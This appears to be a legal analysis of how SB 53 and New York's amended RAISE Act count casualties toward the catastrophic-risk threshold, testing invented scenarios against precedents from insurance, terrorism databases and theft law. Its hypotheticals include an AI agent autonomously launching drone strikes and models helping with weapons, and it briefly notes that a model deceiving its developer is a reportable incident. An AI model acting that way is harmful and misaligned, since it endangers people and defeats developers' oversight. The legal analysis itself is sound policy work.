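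The reporting rules are another reason to reject the reading that treats a whole deployment as a single incident. Both states ask for "the date of the critical safety incident" and give a developer days to report one after learning of it, whereas a deployment can last for years. A critical safety incident is not quite the same as the "single incident" in the definition of catastrophic risk, but a court would expect the legislature to use "incident" in roughly the same way throughout a short law.

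Treating each attack as a separate incident is closest to ordinary speech. Police who attend three bombings in a week would normally record three incidents. On this reading, "single" has a clear function, which is to prevent casualties from different attacks from being added together.

A single incident must be able to include earlier help that led to the attack. The incident has to involve the model "providing" assistance or "engaging" in conduct, and help with a weapon usually comes before the attack, sometimes by months. If an incident included only the attack itself, the model would hardly ever be providing assistance during it, and the weapons item would cover almost nothing. Including earlier help extends the incident back in time, but it doesn't combine separate attacks into one incident.

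Second, the harm only has to arise *from* the incident, so it can spread further than the incident. One release of a pathogen could kill people in 30 cities over six months. One cyberattack on software that hundreds of hospitals use could cause deaths in many of them. Both are single incidents in the ordinary sense, so deaths in many places do not necessarily mean there were many incidents.

A "single incident" could be read as one continuous run of a model, from when someone sets it to work on a task until it finishes or someone stops it. On this reading, an assessor cannot combine separate runs. The wording gives this reading some support, because the sentence identifies the incident by what the model does. The definition of "critical safety incident" similarly includes a model deceiving its developer, which can be an incident even if nobody has been hurt.

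Counting each run as one incident works reasonably well for an AI agent that carries out an attack itself, but badly for a chatbot that gives advice. If the cell asked all its questions in one long conversation, its 12 bombings would be one incident, but if its members opened a new chat for each bombing, there would be 12 incidents. The legislatures are unlikely to have made a billion-dollar threshold depend on that difference. Counting by run would also treat about 26 unrelated assaults as one incident if an agent arranged one each week during an unbroken six-month run. It is also unclear whether 30 copies of a model working together would count as one run or 30.

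A "single incident" is best read as a single attack, and a model's continuous run is evidence of where that attack ends. If a model launches repeated strikes under one instruction, without pausing for a person to decide what happens next, there is good reason to treat the strikes as one attack. If people stop, regroup and choose a new target, they have begun another attack, even if they use the same chatbot.

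The statutory wording gives assessors little further guidance. It sets no limit on the time or distance between attacks and doesn't mention a common plan. Insurers, criminal courts and compilers of terrorism data have tests for when to treat several events as one, but neither legislature adopted one of these tests.

### What earlier drafts used instead

Drafters tried several ways of counting harm toward the threshold in these laws and their predecessors. The earliest examples come from SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to take safety measures before training them.

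| Text | Words about counting | What they applied to |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, drafts of 8 April and 5 June 2024 | "a single incident or multiple related incidents" | Damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| SB 1047 as passed in August 2024, then vetoed | "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" | Casualties and damage from such cyberattacks |
| 2025 RAISE text | None | – |
| SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Casualties and property damage |
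| SB 53 as enacted, and the amended RAISE Act | "a single incident" | Casualties and property damage |

The change within SB 53 is the most informative because it happened in the same sentence of the same bill. The July draft included the phrase "course of conduct", which would have described the cell's three weeks of bombing well, but the phrase had been removed by the 5 September version. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* gives the same July wording, so the phrase was not a slip by the committee's staff.

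The public record contains little about when and why these words were removed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised changes to the bill for its July hearing, but none concerned these words. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Assembly amended the bill on 5 September, and CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) quotes the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that members had "substantially amended" it on the floor since July. The 5 September amendment most likely removed the words. The committee's September analysis lists "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the concessions to the bill's opponents but doesn't mention these words. The Senate gave the bill final approval eight days after the amendment.

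California courts give weight to such deletions. In *Rich v. State Board of Optometry* (1965), a state appeal court treated the removal of a provision from a bill as strong evidence that the final act should not be read to include it. A lawyer who argues that "single incident" covers a whole campaign is asking the court to restore what the legislature took out. The cut may have had a less significant reason, since "scheme" is a word from fraud law and the drafters might have dropped it when they rewrote the rest of the definition. However, that doesn't explain why they also removed "course of conduct".

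The deletion matters less for attacks that come close together. A riot or a night of arson, for example, is both an incident and a course of conduct. Cutting the wider term means that being a course of conduct is no longer enough, but it does not limit an incident to one explosion or one victim. The deletion therefore weakens the case for covering the cell's attacks much more than the case for covering the drone run.

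SB 1047 is weaker evidence, but it shows how the drafters used "incident". The April draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure through "a single incident or multiple related incidents". The same words appear in the June draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The drafters therefore treated incidents as "multiple" even when they were related by a common plan or attacker. This weakens the cell's best argument, that the same people carried out all 12 bombings for the same purpose.

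The California Legislature replaced that phrase with "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" in the version that both houses passed. Wiener and his colleagues had therefore twice drafted language covering a series, a year before they passed SB 53 without any. Courts often reason that when a legislature knows how to include something and leaves it out, it did not intend to include it.

That inference calls for caution for several reasons. SB 1047 never became law, and a vetoed bill is poor evidence of what a later legislature intended. It also had a different structure, with a duty of care and no number for "mass casualties". The veto message, as the Assembly committee quotes it, criticises the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models and doesn't mention counting attacks, so the governor's stated objections can't explain why SB 53 dropped the series wording. Both phrases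 appeared only in the part of SB 1047 about cyberattacks. The parts about weapons and autonomous crime had no wording about the number of events, which could mean that the drafters assumed casualties would be added up there or that they never considered the question.

The spring drafts give little support to an attempt to revive the property-only reading. A lawyer might point out that the incident wording was originally attached to a sum of money and not to casualties, but by August the series wording covered casualties too, and the July 2025 analysis of SB 53 applied the incident wording to both kinds of harm.

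New York's 2025 RAISE text didn't mention incidents in its definition of critical harm, so a court could have added up casualties from separate attacks as long as the developer's model had caused or materially enabled them. The text did use the word "incident" in defining a reportable "safety incident", so the term was available for the definition of critical harm too. The 2026 amendment adopted California's definition, which includes the strict "single incident" limit.

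New York's legislators probably adopted the "single incident" limit as part of matching their law to California's, though they may have deliberately chosen to stop aggregation. Their reason makes little practical difference to a court, which can't read the amended Act as though those words were missing.

California's July draft would not have covered the cell. It would have counted the 12 bombings together, but it required more than 100 casualties and the cell caused 90. The enacted law requires only 51 but does not count the bombings together. Among the four invented cases, only the plotters, with 120 casualties, exceed the draft's threshold, but the draft would not have covered them either, because 40 strangers do not share a "single" scheme. Of these bills, only the 2025 RAISE text had a numerical threshold that could plausibly have covered the plotters.

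### Counting to 51

Once the assessor has decided what belongs to the incident, they add up the people killed or seriously injured in it, and the total must be at least 51. The sentence could also be read as requiring either 51 deaths or 51 serious injuries, but the legislature could easily have repeated the number if it had wanted two separate tests. Each person counts once, even if they have several serious injuries or are seriously injured and die later.

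"Serious injury" is harder to interpret, since neither law defines it and the two states' criminal laws define similar terms differently. The battery section of California's Penal Code lists concussion, loss of consciousness and a broken bone as examples of serious bodily injury. New York's Penal Law defines serious physical injury more narrowly, as an injury that creates a substantial risk of death or has grave or protracted effects, such as long-term loss of the use of an organ. A court could adopt either definition but wouldn't have to.

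The difference between the two definitions could decide whether an attack meets the threshold. Suppose a bombing kills 10 people, leaves 20 with lasting disabilities and breaks the bones of another 25, who recover fully within weeks. The total is 55 under California's definition, which meets the threshold, but probably 30 under New York's, which falls short. A developer operating in both states would be sensible to use the broader definition, at least when assessing risks in advance, and to record the narrower total as well.

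It is also unclear whether psychological injury counts. In the copy of SB 53 held by AGORA, the rules on critical safety incidents refer to "bodily injury" in one place and "serious physical injury" in another, while the definition of catastrophic risk says only "serious injury". A lawyer could argue that this broader wording includes severe trauma. If so, a bomb in a crowded station might cause more than 50 serious injuries without physically harming most of the victims. But "serious injury" appears next to "death", which suggests that the legislature was thinking of physical harm, and a court would probably hesitate to widen the threshold so much. Still, the argument isn't frivolous, so an assessor should keep a separate count of people treated for serious psychological harm.

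The $1 billion property threshold is even harder for a series of attacks to reach, because the single-incident limit applies to property under either reading of the grammar. If each of the cell's 12 bombings did $90 million of damage, the total would be $1.08 billion, but each bombing would fall far short of the threshold.

Published summaries can get the numbers badly wrong. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* describes critical harm under New York's earlier text as seriously hurting "100 million people", when the real figure was 100. Someone who relied on the article would conclude that no terrorist attack could qualify. The author may have confused the figure with the $100 million in training spending that made a company subject to that version.

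### The four cases

The table shows how many casualties fall within one incident under each candidate unit, again assuming that the model's conduct is on the statutory list.

| Case | Each attack or site | One continuous run | Whole deployment | Single incident with more than 50 casualties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unconnected plotters | 3 | 3 | 120 | No |
| The bombing cell | 14 at most | Up to 90, depending on the chats | 90 | Probably not |
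| The drone run | 12 at most | 75 | 75 | Probably |
| The assembled plot | 60 | 60 | 60 | Yes |

The unconnected plotters' attacks are clearly not a "single incident." They have different plans, times and victims, and nothing links them except a product that millions of other people also use. Their casualties would count together only under the deployment reading, which would make the word "single" almost redundant.

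The case for treating the bombing cell's attacks as a single incident is stronger, but the law still probably doesn't cover them. The cell's members stopped after each bombing and decided to carry out another, and the deleted words "course of conduct" described exactly that pattern. The case for coverage would improve if the cell used a toxic agent made with a model's help. The weapons item covers help with the "creation or release" of a weapon, so a lawyer could argue that the creation was the incident and that all 90 casualties arose from it. This argument would be fairly persuasive if the cell made one batch with the model's help and used it 12 times, but much weaker if the cell went back to the chatbot and made a new weapon for each attack. Even with one batch, a court could easily reject the argument, because people would not normally call the making of a weapon the "incident" in which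 its victims died.

The drone run is the closest call. If each site is a separate incident, the largest has 12 casualties, and a developer would certainly argue for that reading. But one agent sent all 30 drones in one night, and no person decided between strikes whether to continue. Most people would call that one attack on 10 places. A court that accepted one cyber intrusion into 10 hospitals as a single incident would also need a reason to treat 10 drone strikes differently. The developer could fairly reply that an intrusion may be one act with many effects, while each drone strike is a separate act, which is why the answer in the table is "probably".

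Small changes to the facts would weaken the case for treating the drone run as a single incident. If the agent attacked five sites and then waited for its user to approve the next five, there would be a reason to count two incidents, and the user's approval might also take the conduct outside the autonomy item. If the user restarted the agent the following week, the two nights would almost certainly be separate incidents. The log of instructions to the agent is therefore as important as the list of sites.

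The assembled plot meets the threshold without combining casualties from separate attacks, because all 60 come from one. The law requires an incident involving "a frontier model", but three models can each fit that description in the same incident. If a court decided that 10 of the injuries weren't serious, however, the total would fall to exactly 50 and the plot would no longer qualify.

A "no" in the table means that the casualties of that series do not add up to the statutory harm, but a developer may still have to consider the series when assessing future risks. The definition covers a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties, and an attack that caused 14 may show that a similar attack in a more crowded place could cause 60. If the cell's bombings used listed help from a model, the developer would have to consider that possibility even though none of the 12 reached the threshold. The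 small attacks would be evidence that a large one is foreseeable, and the assessor would not need to add their casualties together.

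## Tests from other fields for when several attacks are one incident

When a statute doesn't clearly define a word, judges start with its ordinary meaning and often look next at how other areas of law use it. Terrorism researchers, federal officials, insurers and prosecutors have very different rules for counting harmful events. None of these rules binds a court applying SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, but lawyers on either side will cite the ones that support their case.

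The London bombings of 7 July 2005 are a good real case for testing the rules, although they involved no AI model. Four suicide bombers killed 52 other people. Three bombs went off on Underground trains within about a minute of each other, shortly before 9 a.m., and the fourth went off on a bus almost an hour later.

| Bomb | People killed, without the bombers |
|---|---|
| Train near Aldgate | 7 |
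| Train at Edgware Road | 6 |
| Train between King's Cross and Russell Square | 26 |
| Bus in Tavistock Square | 13 |
| Total | 52 |

The deaths exceed 50 only if all four bombs count together, since the train bombs killed 39 people. The bombs also injured hundreds of people, and in a real assessment the serious injuries might put a single train over the threshold, so the comparison below uses only deaths.

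### Time and place in the terrorism database

The strictest rule comes from the Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of attacks since 1970 compiled by START, a research centre at the University of Maryland. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) treats events as a single incident only if they happen at the same time and in the same place. For example, it counts four truck bombs that explode almost simultaneously in different parts of a city as four incidents. The London bombings closely match that example and would count as four incidents, the worst with 26 deaths.

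The rule allows one incident to have several stages. If militants shoot the guards at the edge of a refinery and then blow up the refinery, that is one incident. If a bomb goes off and gunmen return the next day to attack police working at the scene, those are two incidents, even though the place is the same. Length alone doesn't split an incident, so a hijacking that lasts days is still one.

Under this rule, the unconnected plotters carry out 40 incidents and the bombing cell carries out 12. The assembled plot counts as one incident, assuming it strikes one place. The drone run counts as 10, one for each site, even if every drone struck in the same second.

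START's rule, set out under the heading "Single Incident Determination", is meant to keep a worldwide count consistent. A developer's lawyer would like it, and anyone can apply it from press reports. But the database can split attacks without losing the connection between them, because since 2014 a separate field has linked attacks that belonged to one coordinated event. A researcher can use that field to regroup the London bombings. The AI laws give an assessor no such second step. The codebook also has a default that would work badly in law. When reports don't give the time lag or the exact locations, START's coders enter a single incident, so an assessor who copied that rule would tend to find larger incidents when they knew less about the attacks.

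### "Single incident" in federal criminal law

Congress also used the phrase "single incident" in a law that took effect in January 2013, after the Newtown school shooting. The law defines "mass killings" as "3 or more killings in a single incident" and allows the Attorney General and the FBI to help investigate when state or local officials ask. Nobody's guilt depends on the definition, so courts have had little reason to interpret it.

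The closest thing to an interpretation of the statutory definition is *Mass Murder with Firearms* (2015), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress. The report quotes the definition but counts mass shootings under a narrower one, which requires four or more people to be murdered "within one event" in places close to each other. In the Washington sniper attacks of October 2002, two men shot 10 people dead and wounded three. The report counts the five murders of 3 October as one mass shooting, although the snipers fired from several hidden positions in Maryland and Washington over 14 hours. It does not add the murders on other days to that shooting.

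That footnote is weak authority, because the staff were sorting data and wrote only that killings in nearby places within a short time, such as less than 24 hours, "could possibly be considered" a single incident. But other definitions set roughly similar limits. The criminologist Grant Duwe uses a 24-hour limit for mass public shootings. The Congressional Research Service's *How to Define Mass Shootings* (2024) quotes an FBI description of mass murder as killings in the same incident with "no distinctive time period between the murders". It also cites a 2022 federal law on benefits for traumatised police officers and other first responders, which requires the killings to occur "during one event" and in close proximity.

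The London bombings would probably be one incident under this approach, because less than an hour separated the first bomb from the last and all four were in the centre of one city. The drone run would also be one incident if the 10 sites were in the same metropolitan area. If they were in five different states, the proximity requirement would be hard to meet.

The bombing cell fails this test because its attacks took three weeks and the members regrouped after each one. Its campaign is closer to what Congress calls "serial killings", which a 1998 statute defines as "a series of three or more killings" with common features that suggest the same culprits. A developer's lawyer would point out that Congress wrote "series" for killings spread over time and "single incident" for killings that happen together, and that the AI laws use only "single incident".

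FBI profilers distinguish spree murder from serial murder by whether the killer had an emotional "cooling-off" period between killings. That test makes little sense for an AI agent, which might wait two days only because the wind was too strong to fly drones. The closest equivalent is a gap in which a person could have stopped the agent or given it a new target. This is also the kind of gap that matters on the best reading of the statutory text.

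### The World Trade Center and the missing definition

Insurers have long disputed how to count occurrences, because many policies set their limits and deductibles "per occurrence". In July 2001 Silverstein Properties, the new leaseholder of the World Trade Center, arranged about $3.5 billion of cover per occurrence. On 11 September two hijacked planes struck the towers 16 minutes apart, and the loss far exceeded $3.5 billion. The company and the other owners could recover up to about $3.5 billion if the attacks counted as one occurrence, and up to about $7 billion if they counted as two.

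The main appeal decision was *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003). Three of the insurers had agreed to cover the buildings on a broker's form that defined an occurrence as all losses from "one cause or … one series of similar causes", regardless of the time or area involved. The court held that any reasonable person would see two crashes under a single coordinated plan as at least a series of similar causes, so the crashes were one occurrence for those insurers and no trial was needed.

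A fourth insurer, Travelers, had used a form that didn't define "occurrence." The leaseholder argued that the word had a settled meaning in New York law that made two impacts two occurrences. Walker disagreed and left the question to a jury, which could have found either two crashes or one continuous planned event. Commentators could not predict the result from the earlier cases. *Occurrence Complexities Galore Arise* argued that a single occurrence would be supported by how close the two blows were in time and place. Derrington, in *Occurrences*, pointed out that the first plane did no severe damage to the other tower, which is the simplest argument for two occurrences.

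On 6 December 2004, a jury found that the World Trade Center attack was two occurrences under the policies of a group of insurers whose terms did not define "occurrence". The finding was worth up to $1.1 billion more to the leaseholder (Pasich, 2005, *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision*). In *SR Intern. Business Ins. v. World Trade Center*, the court heard appeals from both phases of the jury trial and let the verdicts stand, again in an opinion by Walker.

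The attacks that morning therefore counted as one occurrence under some contracts and two under others, because only some contracts included wording about a "series". The AI laws resemble the contracts without that wording. A lawyer for the bombing cell's victims could point out that those contracts went to a jury, so a common plan can at least make the question arguable. But the jury found two occurrences, even though members of one organisation had attacked neighbouring buildings 16 minutes apart.

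Walker's opinion also discusses *Newmont Mines v. Hanover Insurance* (1986), in which two parts of a roof collapsed under snow several days apart. The trial judge told the jury to decide whether this was "a single, continuous event or incident" or separate incidents "not causally related". The jury found two losses, and the appeal court approved the instruction. An assessor could use this test almost word for word. The cell's bombings would count as separate incidents, because they came days apart and did not cause one another. The test would not settle whether the drone run was one incident, because a jury could see one agent carrying out one instruction overnight as continuous.

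### New York's "unfortunate event"

New York has a more definite rule for liability insurance, which pays when a policyholder harms other people. It comes from *Arthur A. Johnson Corp. v. Indemnity Insurance Co.* (1959). During a rainstorm, temporary walls in two adjacent buildings collapsed 50 minutes apart, and both buildings flooded. The insurer called it one accident because one storm had caused everything. The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, counted two accidents because the unfortunate events were the collapses, and neither collapse caused the other.

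*Appalachian Insurance v. General Electric* (2007) is the leading modern case. General Electric had sold steam turbines with asbestos insulation for installation at more than 22,000 sites, according to Lexplug's student case summary, *Appalachian Insurance v. General Electric Co*. Many people who had breathed the dust sued. Graffeo's opinion for the court, *Appalachian Insurance Company*, explains that the company wanted to group their claims as one occurrence so that the total would exceed its primary cover and reach a further layer of insurance. The company argued that all claims from one product should count as one occurrence, but the court ruled that each person's exposure was separate, according to Mondaq's *New York High Court Links Number of Occurrences to Individual Asbestos Exposure*.

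A New York court identifies the unfortunate event by considering how close the injuries were in time and place, and whether they belong to one chain of causes with no other person or factor intervening. The result depends heavily on the facts. The law firm Simpson Thacher notes that the 2007 ruling would not necessarily prevent several people's claims from being grouped. In *Mt. McKinley Ins. Co. v Corning Inc*, a New York appeals court declined to declare, before the parties had finished gathering evidence, that each of many thousands of claims was a separate occurrence.

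Even so, New York courts have split up events that look closely connected. Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Rules That Series of Related Events Constitutes Three Separate Accidents* (2015) describes a case in which a truck's dump box hit a highway overpass and came loose, then caused problems for other vehicles. A federal court applying the New York test counted three accidents.

Attacks by the same culprit aren't necessarily one incident either. Traub Lieberman's *New York Court Holds Incidents of Sexual Molestation Separate Occurrences* (2013) describes a claim that one priest abused one child from 1996 to 2002, in a church, a car and two homes. Rivera (2013), in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v National Union Fire Ins. Co*, treated the abuse as multiple occurrences. Her colleague Graffeo thought a continuous course of abuse by the same priest was not multiple occurrences, and another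 colleague, Smith, also counted only one. So a long pattern with one perpetrator can persuade some judges, but the bombing cell has a weaker case for a single occurrence than the diocese did, because each bombing had different victims.

Under this test the London bus bombing is almost certainly a separate event, because it came nearly an hour after the train bombings, about the same gap as between the two wall collapses. The train bombs were simultaneous, but different men set them off in different tunnels, so a court would probably separate those too. The drone run is more like a single event because nobody intervened between the strikes. But it involves 10 places, and a New York court would probably count 10 events unless the sites were close together and the drones arrived within minutes.

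### The English test of unity

English judges and arbitrators use a test that suits deliberate attacks better because it considers the attackers' purpose. It began with the Dawson's Field arbitration. In September 1970, Palestinian militants hijacked several airliners. They blew up one in Cairo and, some days later, three at Dawson's Field, an airstrip in Jordan. The arbitrator, Michael Kerr, considered how much unity there was in cause, place, time and the purposes of the people responsible. He counted the destruction of the three airliners at Dawson's Field as one event and the loss in Cairo as another.

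Later English cases use the same four factors, and they have usually treated a common plan as insufficient by itself:

- In *Kuwait Airways v. Kuwait Insurance* (1996), Iraqi forces captured 15 aircraft at Kuwait's airport during the invasion of August 1990. The judge counted one occurrence and said that the question was how the losses would look to an informed observer in the policyholder's position.
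- In *Mann v. Lexington* (2000), rioters in Indonesia damaged a retailer's stores at 22 locations over two days. The Court of Appeal found that these could not be one occurrence, even on the assumption that someone had orchestrated the riots.
- In *Aioi Nissay Dowa v. Heraldglen* (2013), arbitrators had treated the attacks on the two towers of the World Trade Center as two events, despite the shared plot and the short interval. The High Court upheld their decision.

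The last two cases make it harder to argue that several attacks are one event. If two planes hitting one complex 16 minutes apart can be two events, four bombs across London in an hour are probably four. The bombings have unity of purpose but not of time or place. The drone run has a stronger claim to being one event because one agent launched all the drones, whereas each plane on 11 September had its own team of hijackers. But with 10 separate sites, it looks more like the Indonesian stores than the airstrip. If all 30 drones had attacked 10 buildings on one university campus, an English court would probably find one event.

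The English test doesn't produce a number, and two careful people could apply it to the same facts and disagree. It matches how people talk, which is useful to a court but not much help to a developer with 72 hours to decide whether to report.

### California's underlying cause, and the release of a model as the cause

California courts tend to look further back in the chain of causes than New York courts do. They look for the underlying cause of the injuries, and if one cause continued without interruption, they usually find one occurrence, however many people it hurt and however long it lasted. They find several occurrences if the injuries had several independent causes or if the original cause was interrupted.

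*EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996) is the case that most helps the bombing cell's victims. Thieves stole diesel from a fuel company more than 650 times over a period of months, and each loss was smaller than the company's deductible. A California appeal court held that the thefts could be one occurrence if they were part of a single organised scheme. By that reasoning, 12 bombings by one group under one plan could also be one occurrence, and London clearly would be.

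The unconnected plotters have no common scheme and share only the chatbot, so a lawyer would have to argue that the developer's release of the model, or its failure to add better safeguards, was the single cause of all 40 attacks. Some case law supports looking at a manufacturer's conduct this way. In *Chemstar v. Liberty Mutual* (1994), plaster made with a company's lime had developed pits in 28 homes. A federal appeals court, applying California law, found one occurrence, the company's failure to warn that the product was unsuitable indoors.

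New York courts have rejected the equivalent argument. General Electric's turbines all lacked the same warning, but the Court of Appeals still counted each exposure separately. In *ExxonMobil Corp. v Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's, London*, a lower New York appeal court took the same approach to claims over a manufacturer's product. It reasoned that the parties could easily have written a definition that grouped such claims if they had wanted to. The two AI laws use identical words, but the courts that will interpret them have nearly opposite habits, so a California judge might take the release argument seriously where a New York judge would quickly dismiss it.

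The argument should fail in California too. The lime damaged the plaster through its own chemistry, and homeowners and builders did nothing unusual. The chatbot's answers harmed nobody until 40 people had each decided to commit a crime, obtained what they needed and carried it out. Those decisions are independent causes in the ordinary sense. The argument also depends on the whole-deployment reading, which fits the statutory text poorly.

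The release argument is somewhat stronger when a defect in the model causes the harm with no human decision in between. Suppose a faulty update caused one model's agents to attack 40 sites on the same afternoon without any user telling them to. A California court could reasonably treat the update as the incident and the 40 attacks as its effects.

### Why insurance rules may not carry over

In insurance cases, the judge tries to determine what the policyholder and insurer meant by their contract, and the answer can change with the policy form they used, as it did for the World Trade Center. No developer negotiated the AI laws as a party to a contract, and a court has to give the statutory words one meaning for everyone.

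Insurance also differs from the AI laws in that the same number of occurrences can favour either the policyholder or the insurer. *Grouping Language in NY After GE Footnote Number Three* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2010) explains that many separate occurrences may maximise a policyholder's primary cover if there is no deductible, while a single occurrence is more likely to bring in the excess insurers. Judges know this, and some of their rules reflect it. Under the AI laws, a larger incident always means more duties for the developer.

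Many liability policies also contain wording beyond the term "occurrence". General Electric's excess policies covered "continuous or repeated exposure to conditions", according to a 2005 lower-court ruling in *Appalachian Ins. Co. v General Elec. Co*. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain nothing similar.

In his World Trade Center opinion, Walker declined to apply liability cases such as *Johnson* to property insurance, because liability cover depends on the policyholder's own negligence and exists partly to compensate injured outsiders. If a counting rule doesn't transfer easily between kinds of insurance, a court should also hesitate to apply it to a statute on AI safety reports. The cases are still worth citing for their facts, which show that experienced judges can find two separate events within a quarter of an hour, and that the number usually depends on which cause the court selects.

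### Laws that add up small losses

Some other statutes also set thresholds, and people have argued over whether small harms can be combined to meet them. The closest parallel is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Most private claims under it require a loss of at least $5,000 within one year.

In *In re DoubleClick* (2001), internet users sued an advertising company that had placed tracking files (cookies) on their computers. No individual had lost close to $5,000, so they wanted to add their losses together. The federal court in New York held that losses could be combined across victims and over time only if they came from a single act. It treated the company's access to each computer as a separate act, and the claim failed.

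Three years later, in *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com*, the federal appeals court that covers California allowed losses from several intrusions to be added together. Getloaded ran a website that matched truck drivers with freight, and it had repeatedly broken into a competitor's site. It argued that no single intrusion had caused $5,000 of loss. The court replied that the statute set a total for the year and had no wording that limited it to a single act.

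The reasoning in *Getloaded* weighs against combining attacks under SB 53, although lawyers who want to combine them will cite it. The court refused to add a limit that Congress had left out, and a court that takes the same approach to SB 53 can hardly remove a limit that the legislature put in. Legislatures can relax such a limit themselves, as Congress did in October 2001, when it amended the hacking law so that, in cases brought by the federal government, losses from "a related course of conduct" affecting other computers count towards the $5,000.

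California theft law more readily treats several acts as one. Theft now generally becomes grand theft when the value taken exceeds $950. In *People v. Bailey* (1961), a woman had received a series of welfare payments after concealing a change in her household. The California Supreme Court held that thefts too small to be grand theft separately could be added together if they came from "one intention, one general impulse, and one plan".

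The judges in *Bailey* did this without statutory language about a series, which makes the case the best precedent for a court that wants to combine the cell's bombings. The legislature has since added the rule to section 487 of the Penal Code, where it applies to "distinct but related acts" with one intention, impulse and plan. A later amendment lists evidence of such a plan, including that the acts had the same perpetrators, were similar or took place within 90 days. The bombing cell would satisfy every item on that list. The unconnected plotters would fail the test because they had 40 separate intentions and plans.

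But the theft law that the court interpreted in *Bailey* set only a value threshold and did not require a single taking. The rule also keeps thieves from avoiding a felony charge by stealing $900 at a time. That purpose doesn't apply to SB 53, because attackers don't divide a bombing campaign into small attacks to keep a chatbot's developer below the threshold.

The California Supreme Court has also limited the rule. In *People v. Whitmer* (2014), the manager of a motorcycle dealership had arranged 20 fraudulent sales and argued that one scheme meant one crime. The court held that separate thefts, each large enough to be grand theft, can be separate crimes even under an overall scheme. It did not apply that holding to him because earlier appeal courts had said otherwise. A common plan therefore does not always make many acts one crime, even in theft law, where California combines acts most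 readily.

### The tests against the cases

The table shows how many incidents there would probably be under each test. The counts for the insurance and theft rules are by analogy, since nobody designed those rules for casualties.

| Test | London bombings | Unconnected plotters | Bombing cell | Drone run, one night | Assembled plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism database | 4 | 40 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
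| Federal "mass killings", with a limit of about a day | Probably 1 | 40 | 12 | 1 if the sites are close together | 1 |
| New York's unfortunate event | Probably 4 | 40 | 12 | Probably 10 | 1 |
| English unity test | Probably 4 | 40 | 12 | Probably several | 1 |
| California's underlying cause | 1 | 40, unless the model's release is the cause | Possibly 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *DoubleClick*: one act | 4 | 40 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
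| *Getloaded*: total over a year | Added together | Not added | Added together | Added together | 1 |
| California theft: one plan | Added together | Not added | Added together | Added together | 1 |

The plotters' attacks can count as one incident under these tests only if a court accepts the release of the model as their cause. The assembled plot counts as one incident under every test, because the tests count attacks rather than suppliers of help. The results differ for the bombing cell and the drone run. The tests that would combine the cell's attacks rely on a common scheme or a yearly total, and the AI laws mention neither.

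Changing only the length of the drone run shows where the tests give different results. Suppose the agent still attacks 10 sites with 30 drones under one instruction and without human intervention, but over a longer time. In the longest version, it attacks one site about every two days for three weeks.

| Test | When the drone run stops being one incident |
|---|---|
| Terrorism database | Immediately, because there are 10 sites |
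| Federal "mass killings" | After about 24 hours |
| New York's unfortunate event | Probably once the strikes are more than a few minutes apart |
| English unity test | Probably at once for scattered sites; for a single campus, when the strikes fall on different days |
| California's underlying cause | Not within three weeks, unless someone gives a new instruction |
| *DoubleClick* | Immediately, if each strike is an act |
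| *Getloaded* | After a year |
| California theft | Not within three weeks |

Splitting the drone run into just two or three incidents can put each one below the threshold. No site has more than 12 casualties, so four sites can have at most 48, and an incident needs at least five sites to reach 51. If the agent attacked four sites on the first night and three on each of the next two, the attacks would count as three incidents under a test with a 24-hour limit, all below the threshold. If it attacked five sites on each of two nights, one night could reach 51 only if the casualties were heavily concentrated on that night.

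A court would probably give the federal definition more weight than the others because it uses the same phrase for the same kind of event. A limit of about a day also fits ordinary speech, in which 10 strikes over three weeks would be a campaign. The hardest case is a series of attacks that continues through two or three nights without a pause. A lawyer could compare it to a siege or a hijacking, which remains one incident for as long as it lasts. That argument would work only if the drones were in action more or less continuously, and not if the agent was just waiting for the next night.

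## What "materially contribute" requires

The assembled plot caused 60 casualties in one attack, so it meets the threshold without counting any other attacks. Three developers' models helped the attackers, and it is less clear whether each developer "materially" contributed to those casualties. For the unconnected plotters the problem is reversed, because one developer's chatbot helped with all 40 attacks, but perhaps only slightly each time.

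Neither law defines "materially contribute". AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the text of New York's amendment, each use the phrase twice in defining catastrophic risk, once in the main sentence and once in an exclusion for harm that a model causes "in combination with other software". SB 53's whistleblower rules repeat the definition, with both uses. A court would probably borrow a standard from negligence law, where judges have long decided how much someone must add to a harm to count as one of its causes.

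### Who contributes, and to how many casualties

In the main definition, the contributor is a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so no single answer has to be material. If a group asks a chatbot 300 small questions while preparing an attack, all 300 answers result from the developer's deployment of the chatbot, and the assessor should weigh them together. Help from two models from the same developer should probably count together too, because both laws require reports on incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". An assessor can't combine help from different developers, because the definition refers to the activity of "a frontier developer", so each of the three companies in the assembled plot needs its own assessment.

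The developer must also have contributed to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Suppose a toxic agent caused 45 of the plot's 60 casualties and a bomb at the exits caused the other 15. A model that helped choose the site and time contributed to all 60. A model that helped only with the agent contributed to 45, so its developer would fall below the threshold even though the attack as a whole exceeded it.

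The laws count each person whose death or injury a developer contributed to, whatever the developer's share of the blame, so an assessor should not divide the casualties among the contributors. If there are 60 casualties and three developers contributed equally to all of them, the assessor should consider 60 for each developer, not 20.

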